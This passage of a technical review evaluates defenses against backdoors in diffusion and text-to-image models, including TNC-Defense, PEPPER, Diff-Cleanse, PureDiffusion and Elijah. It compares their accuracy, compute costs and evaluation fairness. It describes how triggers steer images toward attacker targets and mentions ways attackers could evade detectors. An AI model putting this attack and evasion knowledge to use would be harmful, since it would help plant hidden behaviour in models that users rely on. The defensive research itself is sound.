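Jiang and colleagues found that pruning removed the backdoor even when the recovered trigger activated it only weakly, so Diff-Cleanse may depend less than other methods on accurate inversion. They also found that deleting individual weights, as some defenses for image classifiers do, often failed because the backdoor tended to return during fine-tuning. A low ASR immediately after cleaning may therefore not last, so an evaluator should fine-tune the cleaned model on harmless data, as its next user might, and measure the ASR again.

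### Removing triggers from text-to-image models

Cleaning a text-to-image model usually begins with finding the trigger in a prompt. T2IShield then edits the cross-attention layers to erase the trigger. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes two unlearning methods that also assume a known trigger. SAU compares the attention patterns of clean and triggered prompts and uses the difference to unlearn the trigger. SKD-CAG trains the model on triggered prompts to match the noise predictions and attention maps that the backdoored model produces for clean ones. SKD-CAG is close to Elijah's L₁, but it uses a triggered prompt instead of triggered noise.

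All three depend on finding the right words, which often fails for longer triggers in the localization tests. Erasing the wrong word can delete a harmless concept and leave the backdoor in place. If the attack has replaced an object, even erasing the right word can do harm. For example, if "beautiful dog" produces a zebra, mapping the phrase to an empty string may stop the zebras, but the phrase still won't produce a dog.

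Wang and colleagues avoid the search for trigger words with a system called TNC-Defense, which detects triggered prompts and then repairs the model. The detector uses the noise predictions that the model makes during generation. At each step t, it computes

dₜ = mean squared difference between the predictions at steps t and t − 1

On a clean prompt, the prediction changes smoothly from step to step. A trigger tends to cause a jump at the steps where it steers the image toward the target. The detector flags a prompt if dₜ exceeds μₜ + kₜσₜ at any step in the first 60% of generation, where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of dₜ over 500 clean prompts.

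The multiplier kₜ ranges from 2.5 at the steps where clean prompts vary most to 6 where they vary least. With a fixed multiplier, each extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. At three standard deviations, a Gaussian score would exceed the limit 0.13% of the time at one step, but about 4% of the time at least once in 30 independent steps.

The detector doesn't need the weights, so an outside auditor could run it on logs supplied by a company. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, its AUROC was 1.00 for VillanDiffusion, 0.96 to 0.97 for two versions of BadT2I, 0.81 for the DreamBooth attack and 0.80 for EvilEdit. Its average was 0.908, compared with 0.844 for NaviT2I in the same test. Even the 0.80 for EvilEdit may come partly from recognizing dogs, because all of the triggered prompts and none of the clean ones mentioned dogs.

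The detector also needs clean prompts run at the user's guidance scale. Wang and colleagues found that its performance dropped sharply when the scales differed, because a larger scale changes the size of the predictions. An attacker might try to hide the jump by confining the backdoor to the last 40% of generation, which the detector ignores. When Wang and colleagues trained BadT2I that way, its ASR was zero. They also trained a backdoor with a penalty on jumps between steps, which made detection harder but visibly harmed the model's images.

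### Repairing the model from one flagged prompt

The repair half of TNC-Defense starts from a single flagged prompt. A language model writes 100 longer prompts that contain it word for word, so all of them contain the trigger even though its exact words are unknown. A clean reference model and the suspicious model each generate an image for every prompt. The suspicious model is then trained with two loss terms, applied only around the steps where the detector found jumps. The first trains it to denoise the reference images correctly when the prompt contains the trigger. The second, with a weight of 0.1, penalizes similar noise predictions for the reference image and the backdoored one.

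Wang and colleagues compared this repair with two methods that edit a known concept. UCE changes the cross-attention layers, and ReFACT changes the text encoder. The table shows, in order, ASR, FID on clean prompts and FID on triggered prompts. Both FIDs measure the distance to images from a clean reference model.

| Attack | Before cleaning | ReFACT | UCE | TNC-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% / 39 / 54 | 0.5% / 39 / 53 | 0.8% / 129 / 75 | 0% / 44 / 46 |
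| BadT2I, sentence | 100% / 41 / 56 | 74.5% / 41 / 50 | 0.1% / 47 / 49 | 0% / 47 / 50 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% / 36 / 134 | 37.3% / 37 / 148 | 0.6% / 112 / 116 | 4% / 44 / 60 |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% / 55 / 179 | 81.7% / 55 / 141 | 91.4% / 73 / 159 | 2% / 35 / 36 |
| Average | 84.9% / 43 / 106 | 48.5% / 43 / 98 | 23.2% / 90 / 100 | 1.5% / 42 / 48 |

UCE had the lowest ASR against EvilEdit, but it tripled the FID on clean prompts. The FID on triggered prompts also stayed high, at 116, which means that UCE removed the zebras without restoring the intended dogs. TNC-Defense left a few more zebras but lowered the FID on triggered prompts from 134 to 60. Under ASR, any image without the target counts as a success for the defense, so FID or a similar measure on triggered prompts is needed to check whether the intended image was restored.

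Wang and colleagues report that the repair invalidates 98.5% of triggered samples on average. This figure is 100% minus the final ASR, so it includes the 15.1% of triggered prompts on which the attacks had failed before any cleaning. The repair lowered the average ASR by 83.4 points. For EvilEdit, 96% of triggered prompts failed after the repair, but 53.2% had failed already, so the repair lowered the ASR by only 42.8 points.

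The average FID on clean prompts is misleading for the same reason as Elijah's. The average fell slightly, from 42.9 to 42.4, but FID rose by 11% to 22% for three of the four attacks. The DreamBooth model's improvement from 55 to 35 offset those increases, probably because the attack had badly damaged this model and training on the reference images repaired it.

The choice of reference model may also have helped TNC-Defense. It trains on images from a clean copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4, and the FIDs appear to measure the distance to images from that same copy. Neither UCE nor ReFACT learns from those images. A defender who had a clean copy of the model under repair could also use that copy instead of repairing the model. Repair is needed more for a model that a company has customized, and a test of that would measure whether the custom subjects and styles survive. In a separate, more realistic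 test, Wang and colleagues repaired the larger Stable Diffusion XL with v1.4 as the reference. The ASR fell to between 0% and 5.5%, and the FID on clean prompts rose by 0.1% to 11%.

The length of training matters as well. When Wang and colleagues applied the same repair to all the denoising steps for the sentence version of BadT2I, they got these results:

| Steps trained | Updates | ASR | FID on clean prompts |
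|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 41.8% | 44.7 |
| All | 100 | 5.2% | 47.0 |
| All | 200 | 0.3% | 50.6 |
| Flagged range only | 50 | 0% | 46.6 |

Training on all the steps seems to fail to remove the backdoor after 50 updates and to succeed after 200, but it does more damage by then. A single pair of ASR and FID values shows only one point in this tradeoff, so two cleaning methods are easiest to compare at the same remaining ASR. Compared this way, restricting the training to the flagged range gave an FID about 4 points lower than training on all the steps.

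Wang and colleagues tested whether the repaired model had forgotten the trigger by repeating the invisible character up to five times in one prompt. The ASR stayed at or near zero, reaching about 0.1% with five copies. This rules out a trigger that was merely weakened, but they tested only the original character. Trying many other rare characters and phrases and looking for the patch would be closer to running trigger inversion again.

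### Rewriting the prompt instead

Prompt perturbation can lower the ASR without changing the backdoor. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *PEPPER* and say they chose this approach deliberately so that their method works for users who can't change the model's weights. They report the ASR for the model combined with the program that rewrites prompts. Anyone who can send a prompt directly to the model can still activate the backdoor.

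PEPPER uses a language model (GPT-4.1 in the main tests) to rewrite each prompt so that the words mean something different but the picture should look the same. For example, "latte" might become "beige beverage". The language model also adds a few unobtrusive details to the scene. PEPPER changes the meaning of the words because phrases close in meaning to a trigger often activate the backdoor too. A model with an EvilEdit backdoor for "beautiful cat", for instance, also drew a zebra for "pretty neko". PEPPER adds details because many attacks become less reliable when the prompt is long.

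The first observation explains why simple rewriting does so badly in the paper's comparison. The table shows results for EvilEdit with the trigger "mb pen", judged by CLIP and by GPT-4o. Textual perturbation is the same group's earlier method, and the table combines its variants.

| Rewriting method | ASR (CLIP) | ASR (GPT-4o) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, replacement probability 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 22.0 |
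| Synonyms, replacement probability 1 | 100% | 100% | 48.6 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 100% | 99% | 11.2 |
| Textual perturbation | 63% | 32% | 85.1 |
| PEPPER | 1% | 0% | 38.0 |

Replacing more words with synonyms more than doubled the FID and didn't stop any attacks. Textual perturbation stopped some, but it badly degraded ordinary images. Chew and colleagues suggest this happened because changing single letters turned some words into others, such as "cat" into "car". PEPPER also degrades ordinary images, since its FID is still more than three times that of plain paraphrasing.

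FID is also a poor measure of the damage from rewriting prompts, because it doesn't measure whether an image matches the user's request. A model asked for a "beige beverage" could draw a cup of tea when the user wanted something else, and a thousand good pictures of tea might still have an excellent FID. The CLIP score would reveal the mismatch if the evaluator compared each image with the original prompt. Comparing it with the rewritten prompt would only show that the model had followed the rewritten prompt.

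On longer captions from the MS-COCO dataset, with GPT-4o as judge, the ASR with PEPPER was zero for RickRolling and the Textual Inversion attack, and 5% and 1% for the two EvilEdit triggers. But Chew and colleagues also report that EvilEdit's ASR on long prompts is zero without any defense, so PEPPER had nothing to remove in that test, and the few successes may be chance matches or judging errors. PEPPER's EvilEdit result in the table above is much better evidence, because there the attack still worked nearly every time after paraphrasing.

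PEPPER did worst against VillanDiffusion with the trigger "latte coffee", which is also the paper's example of how the method works. The target still appeared in 73% of images according to GPT-4o and 81% according to CLIP. T2IShield did even worse, at 95% with both judges. UFID scored 0%, but it is a detector and doesn't recover the picture the user asked for, so its attack success rate isn't comparable with that of a defense that has to generate one. Running UFID on PEPPER's rewritten prompts gave 0% with GPT-4o and 9% with CLIP.

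Replacing GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave similar results on most attacks, including 64% for "latte coffee", so the rewriting doesn't seem to need a very capable language model. It works only against attackers who haven't prepared for it, and Chew and colleagues say future defenders should consider backdoors that work in long prompts.

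## Runtime, memory and data costs

The cost of a defense depends partly on how long the model stays in use. Scanning or cleaning happens once per model, while a prompt filter adds a cost to every image. If F is the fixed cost for a model, c the added cost per prompt and Q the number of prompts:

total cost = F + c × Q

As an illustration, suppose a scan takes two hours on a GPU (the processor that runs these networks) and adds nothing afterwards, while a filter needs no preparation but adds 12 seconds per prompt. The scan costs 7,200 seconds whatever the number of prompts, and the filter reaches the same total after 600. A service with 10,000 prompts a day would spend 33 GPU-hours on the filter every day. For any two defenses, the break-even point is

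Q* = (F₁ − F₂) / (c₂ − c₁)

Scanning ten models before choosing one takes ten times as long as scanning one, which moves the break-even point to 6,000 prompts. Even when the scans and the filter take the same total time, they may not protect equally well, because a filter may catch a trigger that the scan missed. Using both takes their combined time. The filter's 12 seconds can also delay the image for a waiting user.

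The formula leaves out peak GPU memory, which determines whether a defense can run on a given card. It also leaves out the clean data and reference models that a defender may have to collect first.

### Network runs in a trigger search

A trigger search makes many small updates to a candidate trigger and spends most of its time running the denoising network. Elijah needs only the first denoising step for each update. An and colleagues considered using all the steps but judged this too slow, because the sampler must run the earlier steps before it can produce the image at a later one.

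For each update, PureDiffusion runs the sampler to a random step among the first N, then backpropagates the error through every forward pass along the way. With N = 50, an update takes 25 forward and 25 backward passes on average. Truong and Le found that a larger N gave triggers with a higher ASR but made the search slower.

Diff-Cleanse compares finished images, so every update runs the sampler to the end, which takes 1,000 network runs with DDPM or 50 with DDIM. Jiang and colleagues avoid backpropagating through these runs by using the noising formula, in which the starting noise is a linear function of the image, so the gradient for the trigger is a fixed multiple of the gradient for the image. This is a crude approximation of the sampler, but it was good enough for their search and keeps memory from growing with the number of steps.

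### Memory and gradient checkpointing

PureDiffusion's memory does grow with the number of steps. One sampling step has the form

xₜ₋₁ = pₜ xₜ − qₜ M(xₜ, t) + fresh noise

where M is the network and the noise schedule fixes pₜ and qₜ. To carry an error from xₜ₋₁ back to xₜ, the program multiplies it by pₜ − qₜ ∂M/∂x. Computing that derivative requires the network's activations, the intermediate values from that particular run. The backward pass starts with the last run, so the program has to keep the activations of all N runs until then:

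peak memory ≈ W + N × B × A

W is the memory for the weights, which all steps share; B is the batch size; and A is the memory for one image's activations in one run. If A were 50 MB, the activations for a batch of 8 images would need 0.4 GB for one step, 20 GB for 50 steps and 400 GB for 1,000. An RTX 4090, the card that Truong and Le used for their timings, has 24 GB.

A defender can run more steps in the same memory by using smaller batches. In their 2024 paper, Truong and Le used only the first 10 steps, for lack of computing resources, with batches of 40. The 2025 version used up to 50 steps, with batches of 8 for its first loss. The number of steps times the batch size (N × B) is 400 in both cases, so the longer chain needed about the same activation memory. The second loss used batches of 16, which doubles the product to 800. Smaller batches average over fewer noise samples, which makes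 each update less precise.

Gradient checkpointing saves memory at the expense of time. The program discards the activations and keeps only the picture that each step passes to the next. During the backward pass, it reruns the network one step at a time to recreate the activations it needs:

peak memory ≈ W + B × A + N × B × s

where s is the size of one picture, about 12 KB for a CIFAR-10 image. In the example, 50 steps would then need about 0.4 GB instead of 20, and even 1,000 steps would need only 0.5 GB. The price is one more forward run per step. A backward run takes roughly twice as long as a forward one, so each step goes from three units of time to four. Checkpointing therefore makes very long chains possible but not cheap. With N = 1,000, an update would average 500 steps instead of 25, and take about 20 times as long.

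Memory can also affect accuracy. Because of GPU limits, Jiang and colleagues generated 100 images per update at 32 × 32 pixels, 50 at 64 × 64 and 20 at 256 × 256. When the share of similar images is near the detector's threshold of one half, its standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 independent images and 11 with 20, so the detector's result is noisier for the larger images.

### Published runtimes

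The table shows the times reported by Jiang and colleagues and by Truong and Le. The V100 is an older data-center GPU. The resolution listed for PureDiffusion is the one used in most of its experiments.

| Defense and task | GPU | Resolution | Batch size | Steps or passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-Cleanse, search, BadDiffusion | V100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 1,000 sampling steps | 8.4 min |
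| Diff-Cleanse, search, VillanDiffusion | V100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50 sampling steps | 5.2 min |
| Diff-Cleanse, search, TrojDiff | V100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50 sampling steps | 2.2 min |
| Diff-Cleanse, pruning | V100 | 32 × 32 | 16 | 50 noisiest steps | 54–61 s |
| Diff-Cleanse, fine-tuning | V100 | 32 × 32 | 128 | 40 passes through 6,000 images | 38–43 min |
| PureDiffusion, search | RTX 4090 | 32 × 32 | 8, then 16 | up to 50 sampling steps | about 40 s |

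Diff-Cleanse took 42 to 50 minutes per model in total, with more than 80% of that spent on fine-tuning. Training the same models from scratch took 18 to 51 hours, so the defense added less than 4% to the training time. But Jiang and colleagues pruned the smallest share of channels that removed each backdoor. A defender who had to try several shares would need to repeat the pruning, and perhaps the fine-tuning, for each one.

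The search times are for backdoored models, where the search can stop early. A search on a clean model normally runs all 100 updates. The VillanDiffusion search took 5.15 minutes and at most 100 updates, so each update with 50 sampling steps took at least 3.1 seconds on average. With 1,000 steps, an update needs 20 times as many network runs and would take at least a minute if sampling takes up nearly all the time. A full search on a clean model would then take at least 1.7 hours, compared with the published 8.4 minutes. If most downloaded models are clean, the longer time is a better estimate of how long a typical scan takes.

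Jiang and colleagues searched with the DDPM sampler for BadDiffusion and with DDIM for the other two attacks. A defender doesn't know which attack to look for, so covering all three would mean running both kinds of search on every clean model.

PureDiffusion's 40 seconds are surprisingly short for its full schedule of 30 updates with the first loss and 500 with the second. At an average of 25 steps per update, that is 13,250 pairs of forward and backward runs, or 3 milliseconds per pair. PureDiffusion would have to process about 5,000 images per second in both directions, while Diff-Cleanse processed at most 1,600 per second on the V100 with forward runs alone. The RTX 4090 is faster, but probably not by that much. The 40 seconds may cover only the 30 updates with the first loss, which would allow a more plausible 53 milliseconds per pair. Either way, dividing 8.4 minutes by 40 seconds doesn't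 show how much faster one method is than the other.

Neither paper reports peak memory use for its defense, so the batch sizes are the best available clue. The tables in the preprint of Lin and colleagues' benchmark list runtimes only for the attacks, so they don't provide a comparison of all the defenses on one machine.

### The cost of checking each prompt

Counting denoising steps allows prompt detectors to be compared without timing them on the same hardware. The table assumes that an ordinary image takes 50 steps and that the service generates that image anyway. The counts follow from how each detector works and exclude small calculations such as comparing attention maps.

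| Detector | Extra denoising steps per prompt | Share of one image |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, NDDL | None, because they use values from the ordinary run | about 0% |
| NaviT2I, 20-word prompt | Up to 21, one per masked word and one for the full prompt | 42% |
| SET | Up to 30, from six runs of five steps | 60% |
| UFID, four altered copies | 200, from four more images | 400% |

SET runs the model once normally and once for each of its five scaling factors. A service could reuse the normal run as the start of the real image, which would reduce the extra computation to 25 steps. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, which presents SET, reports neither runtime nor memory use, but notes that UFID's repeated queries may make UFID less practical to deploy.

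Before SET can check prompts, it must also run 30 steps for each of its 1,000 clean training prompts, which takes as long as generating 600 images. Including this setup, checking Q prompts takes SET as long as generating 600 + 0.6Q images, compared with about 4Q for UFID. The two are equal after about 176 prompts. This ignores the time to train SET's small network and to set UFID's threshold, but a busy service would still pass that point within hours. The service must repeat SET's setup whenever it changes its model, because the normal responses change too.

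PEPPER uses a language model to rewrite every prompt. It adds no denoising steps, so its overhead depends mainly on the choice of language model.

These figures shouldn't go into the same break-even calculation as the runtimes for Elijah, PureDiffusion or Diff-Cleanse, which look for triggers in the noise. For a Stable Diffusion user, a fast scan for noise triggers doesn't replace checking prompts.

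### Clean data and reference models

Trigger inversion needs no images in any of these three defenses, but the reference models that Elijah and PureDiffusion need for detection can take a long time to train. If a defender had to train 20 clean CIFAR-10 models at 18 hours each, the shortest training time Jiang and colleagues report, the training would take 15 days on one V100. Training 100 models, the number Mo and colleagues used for TERD's cutoffs, would take about 11 weeks. The defender can reuse the models, but only for later scans of similar models.

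Downloading reference models takes far less compute than training them, and Truong and Le took their clean models from Hugging Face. However, a downloaded model may itself have a backdoor. With fewer than 20 reference models, Elijah uses the lowest score among them as its cutoff. A single backdoored reference model could lower that cutoff to the score of a typical backdoored model, and the detector would then miss many backdoors.

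Diff-Cleanse's fixed thresholds avoid most of this overhead, but Jiang and colleagues chose them from experience with other models. A defender with a very different model would probably have to recheck them.

If PureDiffusion has to plant a second backdoor to estimate how strongly the trigger appears in the network's predictions, the extra round of training adds to its fixed computation. A defender could probably reuse the estimate for other models with the same noise schedule.

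Generating the images for cleaning also takes time. Diff-Cleanse uses 6,000 images for a CIFAR-10 model and 3,000 for a model that generates large face images. The published timings don't list this step separately. At the speed estimated above, generating 6,000 images would take at least an hour with the DDPM sampler, which is longer than the fine-tuning. With DDIM, it might take only a few minutes. Elijah and Diff-Cleanse also compare the model with its original version during training, so they need memory for a second set of weights and time for an extra forward pass.

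### The cost of evaluation

Measuring the result can take longer than cleaning the model. Jiang and colleagues generated 10,000 images for each FID and 1,000 for each ASR. At the same estimated speed, those 11,000 images would take at least 1.9 hours on their V100 with 1,000 sampling steps. Evaluating the model both before and after cleaning would take at least 3.8 hours, compared with 50 minutes for the defense itself. The 2,048 images that An and colleagues used would take about a fifth as long as 10,000.

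Evaluation requires more images when an attack works with several samplers. Jiang and colleagues measured FID and ASR separately for each sampler and averaged the results. Their experiments included eleven fast samplers, and testing one model with all of them would take 121,000 images before cleaning and another 121,000 after. At 50 steps per image, sampling would take at least two hours.

Testing model-level detection requires less sampling but many more models. Supporting a claim that the FPR is below 1% requires about 300 clean models. At 18 hours each, training them would take 230 days on one V100. Scanning them with Diff-Cleanse's DDPM search would take at least another 21 days, because clean models need the full search.

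Jiang and colleagues ran their search and cleaning once on each of 373 models, citing limited computing resources, and argued that testing so many models made the results reliable. That argument is reasonable for average accuracy, but one run per model is not enough to tell how often a second search, from a different random start, would change the verdict on the same model.

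## Fair comparison: baselines, ablations and unfamiliar attacks

Elijah detected nearly every backdoored model in its developers' test, but did much worse on some attacks in three later papers. TERD made no errors in its first evaluation, but Truong and Le found that it missed most BadDiffusion models with difficult triggers. Some of this is to be expected, because developers choose attacks, triggers and settings that they know their method can handle, and researchers presenting a newer method have little reason to tune an older one carefully. A benchmark run by people without a new defense to promote should be more neutral, although it can still treat a method unfairly by accident.

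### The BackdoorDM comparison

Lin and colleagues built BackdoorDM to run nine attacks and four defenses on shared models and data. The defenses are Elijah and TERD for noise triggers, and T2IShield and textual perturbation for prompt triggers. Four of the attacks put the trigger in the noise and six target text-to-image models (VillanDiffusion does both), so only about 20 of the 36 possible attack-defense pairs make sense. The version published at NeurIPS 2025 has the same number of attacks and defenses, and its code is public. BackdoorDM doesn't include Diff-Cleanse, PureDiffusion, UFID or NaviT2I, so it can't be used to rank them.

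BackdoorDM scores cleaning separately for backdoors that replace an object and those whose target is a fixed image. For fixed-image targets, the score is the change in mean squared error (MSE) between the triggered outputs and the target. A larger rise means cleaning moved the outputs further from the target. The table compares Elijah's scores with the relative changes that An and colleagues reported in their own test.

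| Attack | BackdoorDM: rise in MSE | Own test: change in ASR | Own test: change in SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.34 | −1.00 | −0.99 to −1.00 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.13 | −0.96 to −1.00 | −0.90 to −1.00 |
| TrojDiff | 0.04 | −1.00 | −0.96 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.00 | not tested | not tested |

In its own evaluation, Elijah almost completely removed the backdoor for every attack tested. In the benchmark, it had a large effect on BadDiffusion, a small one on TrojDiff and none on InviBackdoor.

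### Why the two tests might disagree

Some of the gap could come from the measures. Suppose a backdoored model reproduces the target perfectly and cleaning raises the MSE to 0.04. The ASR then falls from 100% to zero under Jiang and colleagues' cutoff of 0.001, but stays at 100% under Zhang and colleagues' cutoff of 0.05. An MSE rise of 0.04 can therefore accompany a relative change in ASR of −1.00.

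The fall in SSIM is evidence against this, since it suggests that the images no longer resemble the target. It isn't conclusive, because SSIM is very sensitive to noise in plain areas. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives an MSE of only 0.04, but it lowers SSIM from 1 to about 0.02 in a window where the target is a single flat color. A noisy but recognizable picture on a plain background could therefore score badly on SSIM and well on MSE. This is not very likely, since Elijah trains the model to produce ordinary images from triggered noise, not noisy copies of the target.

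The rise in MSE also has a ceiling that depends on the target. If a cleaned model generates images unrelated to the target, the expected error is

MSE = (μₓ − μᵧ)² + σₓ² + σᵧ²

where μₓ and σₓ² are the mean and variance of the pixel values in the generated images, and μᵧ and σᵧ² are those of the target. For images with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.06, this is 0.06 if the target is plain gray and 0.31 if it is plain white. Perfect cleaning would then produce a rise of 0.06 in one case and 0.31 in the other. If TrojDiff and BadDiffusion had the same target, TrojDiff's 0.04 is about an eighth of what cleaning can achieve, and the backdoor clearly survived. With different targets, the two values are hard to compare unless the evaluator also gives the MSE between the target and a clean model's images.

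As with ASR, the starting MSE matters. A change of 0.00 could mean that cleaning did nothing or that the backdoor never worked, and only the MSE before cleaning distinguishes the two.

Elijah's cleaning also depends on the trigger it recovers. If that trigger is wrong, Elijah trains the model to ignore a pattern that the attacker doesn't use. The later papers suggest that recovery is often Elijah's weak point. An and colleagues always used a white square when they varied the size of TrojDiff's trigger. Lin and colleagues' tests of TERD used a gray box or a Hello Kitty picture, and a detailed picture may be harder to recover.

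The value λ = 0.5 is another possible cause. It is almost exactly right for BadDiffusion, where Elijah did best, but Mo and colleagues consider it wrong for TrojDiff. The number of trigger-search updates could also differ. An and colleagues ran 100 for ordinary DDPMs and only 10 for latent diffusion models and models with ODE samplers, so a benchmark that used the same number for all of them would change the method.

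For InviBackdoor, the trigger's faintness is a plausible explanation. On CIFAR-10, Elijah averages the network's predictions over 100 noise samples. Even on clean noise, this average differs from zero by about 0.1 in each of its 3,072 values, which gives it a norm of about 5.5. A trigger with a norm of 2 should shift the average by only about 1. Repeated updates with fresh noise reduce the problem, but the search still has to find a weak signal in a lot of noise.

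Failed trigger recovery seems more likely than a difference in measures, at least for TrojDiff and InviBackdoor. Running Elijah's cleaning with the true trigger instead of the recovered one could test this. If the MSE then rises sharply, the trigger search was the problem. If it stays low, the cleaning itself doesn't work on these attacks.

### Access, data and tuning

Two defenses are hard to compare fairly if one has more access to the model or more clean data. UFID only submits prompts and looks at images, while NaviT2I reads the network's activations. If NaviT2I scores higher, the difference reflects its access to the weights as well as the quality of its method. An evaluator can compare defenses that have the same access, and give each the same clean images or prompts. For cleaning methods, these shared resources include any clean reference model, such as the one TNC-Defense learned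 from.

Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose a method has 11 possible settings, all with a true accuracy of 90%. If its developers test each setting on a different sample of 20 models and report the best result, they will report 98.8% on average. A competitor with the same true accuracy, run once with its default settings, will score 90% on average. The advantage is smaller if all the settings are tested on the same models, because they will tend to fail on the same ones, but it doesn't disappear.

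An and colleagues chose λ in a similar way, using some of the models in their evaluation. This probably inflated their results only a little, because a single number shared by hundreds of models can't fit them closely. But it weakens the claim that the attacks in the test were unknown to the defender. Choosing λ on separate models, or on models backdoored by only one of the attacks, would have avoided the problem.

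A fair evaluator would give every method the same number of tuning trials on the same development models, then fix the settings before using the test set. If that takes too much computing time, using every method's published defaults is a reasonable second choice. Older methods then at least face the same disadvantage as newer ones, though defaults chosen for one image size or sampler may work poorly on the test models.

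Copying a competitor's score from another paper can make a comparison misleading. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, T2IShield's CDA version had an AUROC of 0.998 against BadT2I. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the same detector caught 7.4% of BadT2I's triggered prompts and raised alarms on a benign model 5.4% of the time. If its false positive rate on the backdoored model is also 5.4%, its AUROC there is at most 0.95. A new method could therefore look better or worse than T2IShield depending on which paper supplied the old score. Running every method again on the same prompts is the only reliable way to compare them.

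### Thresholds and attacks that really work

The 2026 semantic-level attack uses a prompt's meaning as its trigger. Its developers tested existing detectors on it and six older attacks, mainly using Stable Diffusion v1.5. The table gives the ASR and the share of prompts that each detector flagged. The first row is for a model without a backdoor.

| Attack | ASR | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield, FTT | T2IShield, CDA |
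|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (benign model) | – | 9.8% | 18.7% | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 90.8% | 99.0% | 85.8% | 96.7% | 68.5% |
| Personalization | 74.5% | 100% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 27.9% |
| RickRolling | 97.6% | 68.6% | 67.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 22.2% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% |
| BadT2I | 53.6% | 96.0% | 46.5% | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| IBA | 66.2% | 83.0% | 25.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
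| Semantic-level attack | 100% | 12.0% | 20.1% | 25.8% | 2.0% |

The detectors have different false alarm rates. UFID flagged more prompts than NaviT2I for the semantic-level attack, but it also raised nearly twice as many false alarms on the benign model. Before comparing detection rates, an evaluator should set every detector's threshold by the same rule, such as a fixed false alarm rate on the same clean prompts.

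BadT2I's target appeared for only 53.6% of triggered prompts (the ASR column), yet NaviT2I flagged 96%. If both figures come from the same prompts, NaviT2I flagged at least 42% of the prompts without the target appearing. Flagging these may be useful, because the trigger might work with another random seed. But a detector that flagged only the prompts that produced the target would stop every successful attack and have a detection rate of only 53.6%.

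A user of the model cares most about triggered prompts that produce the target and escape detection. Their share lies between two limits:

max(0, ASR − TPR) ≤ undetected successes ≤ min(ASR, 1 − TPR)

For BadT2I, at most 4% of triggered prompts can succeed undetected with NaviT2I. With UFID, the share could be from 7.1% to 53.5%, depending on whether UFID flags the prompts that work or those that fail. The semantic-level attack always works, and 88% of its triggered prompts get past NaviT2I. An evaluator who has already generated images to measure the ASR can count undetected successes directly without generating more.

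For cleaning and prompt rewriting too, the evaluator should confirm that the attack works without the defense, using the same prompts, sampler and guidance scale as in the test. The evaluator shouldn't always drop weak attacks, though, because a real attacker may use one.

### Simple baselines

When An and colleagues presented Elijah, they found no earlier defense for diffusion models to compare it with. Their most useful comparison was with ordinary fine-tuning on 10% of the clean data, which left the ASR close to 100%. They show this for three trigger-target pairs, with a stop sign or a box as the trigger and a picture of a hat or a box as the target. All three backdoors came from BadDiffusion, so it isn't certain that fine-tuning fails as completely against other noise attacks.

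Fine-tuning is a good baseline because it is part of Elijah's cleaning. If it had also removed the backdoor, Elijah's trigger search would have added little. For a fair test, both methods need the same images and about the same number of updates. Otherwise, the backdoor's removal could be due to longer training.

Fine-tuning did no better against the semantic-level attack. The attack's developers fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean images, once by updating all its weights and once with a LoRA, and the ASR stayed above 90% both times. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also reports results for different amounts of pruning.

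| Share pruned | ASR | FID | CLIP score on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 23.8 | 25.3 |
| 30% | 97% | 27.3 | 23.2 |
| 40% | 63% | 29.5 | 21.9 |
| 50% | 0% | 47.5 | 17.4 |
| 70% | 0% | 35.5 | 20.6 |
| 90% | 0% | 64.5 | 16.4 |

Pruning removed the backdoor only after it had badly damaged the model. At 50% pruning, FID was twice its original value, but at 70% it was considerably lower and the ASR was still zero. A new cleaning method that reached zero ASR with an FID of 40 would therefore look better than pruning at 50% but worse than pruning at 70%, which is why the baseline needs tuning. Oddly, deleting more of the network improved the images, so repeated runs would help show whether the difference is real.

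*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier benchmark for image classifiers, tests nine defenses against each of eight attacks at five poisoning rates, on several models and datasets, so no defense is tested only in the combinations that suit it. A similar grid for diffusion models would need separate parts for noise and prompt triggers, and should include an undefended model and ordinary fine-tuning in every column.

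### Ablations that isolate a cause

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method, keeping the rest unchanged, to test whether that part is responsible for the result. The fine-tuning baseline is also an ablation of Elijah's cleaning loss, because An and colleagues kept L₃, the ordinary training on clean images, and removed the other two terms. L₁ targets the recovered trigger, and L₂ preserves the response to clean noise. Only the full loss removed the backdoor, so L₃ alone isn't enough, but the comparison doesn't show whether both L₁ and L₂ are necessary. L₂ should protect ordinary images, so a further ablation could remove only L₂ and compare the resulting FID with the full method's. If FID were the same, L₂ would only add computing time.

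The semantic-level attack usually targets a scene with several related objects. In an ablation of the attack rather than the defense, its developers used a single object as the target and ran the same detectors. The table compares the shares of triggered prompts the detectors caught. The last column is estimated from the reported accuracy.

| Detector | Several objects: caught | One object: caught | One object: accuracy | One object: estimated FPR |
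|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 12.0% | 34.0% | 60.2% | 13.6% |
| UFID | 20.1% | 15.7% | 35.5% | 44.7% |
| T2IShield, FTT | 25.8% | 100% | 80.4% | 39.2% |
| T2IShield, CDA | 2.0% | 98.0% | 88.0% | 22.0% |

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* concludes that the single-object target makes detection much easier. This is true for T2IShield, because several objects in different parts of the image keep the attention maps distinct. NaviT2I also caught more triggered prompts with the single-object target, but still missed two thirds of them. UFID caught slightly fewer, so the conclusion doesn't apply to every detector.

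The accuracies make the picture less simple. If a test has equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, which means

FPR = 1 + TPR − 2 × accuracy

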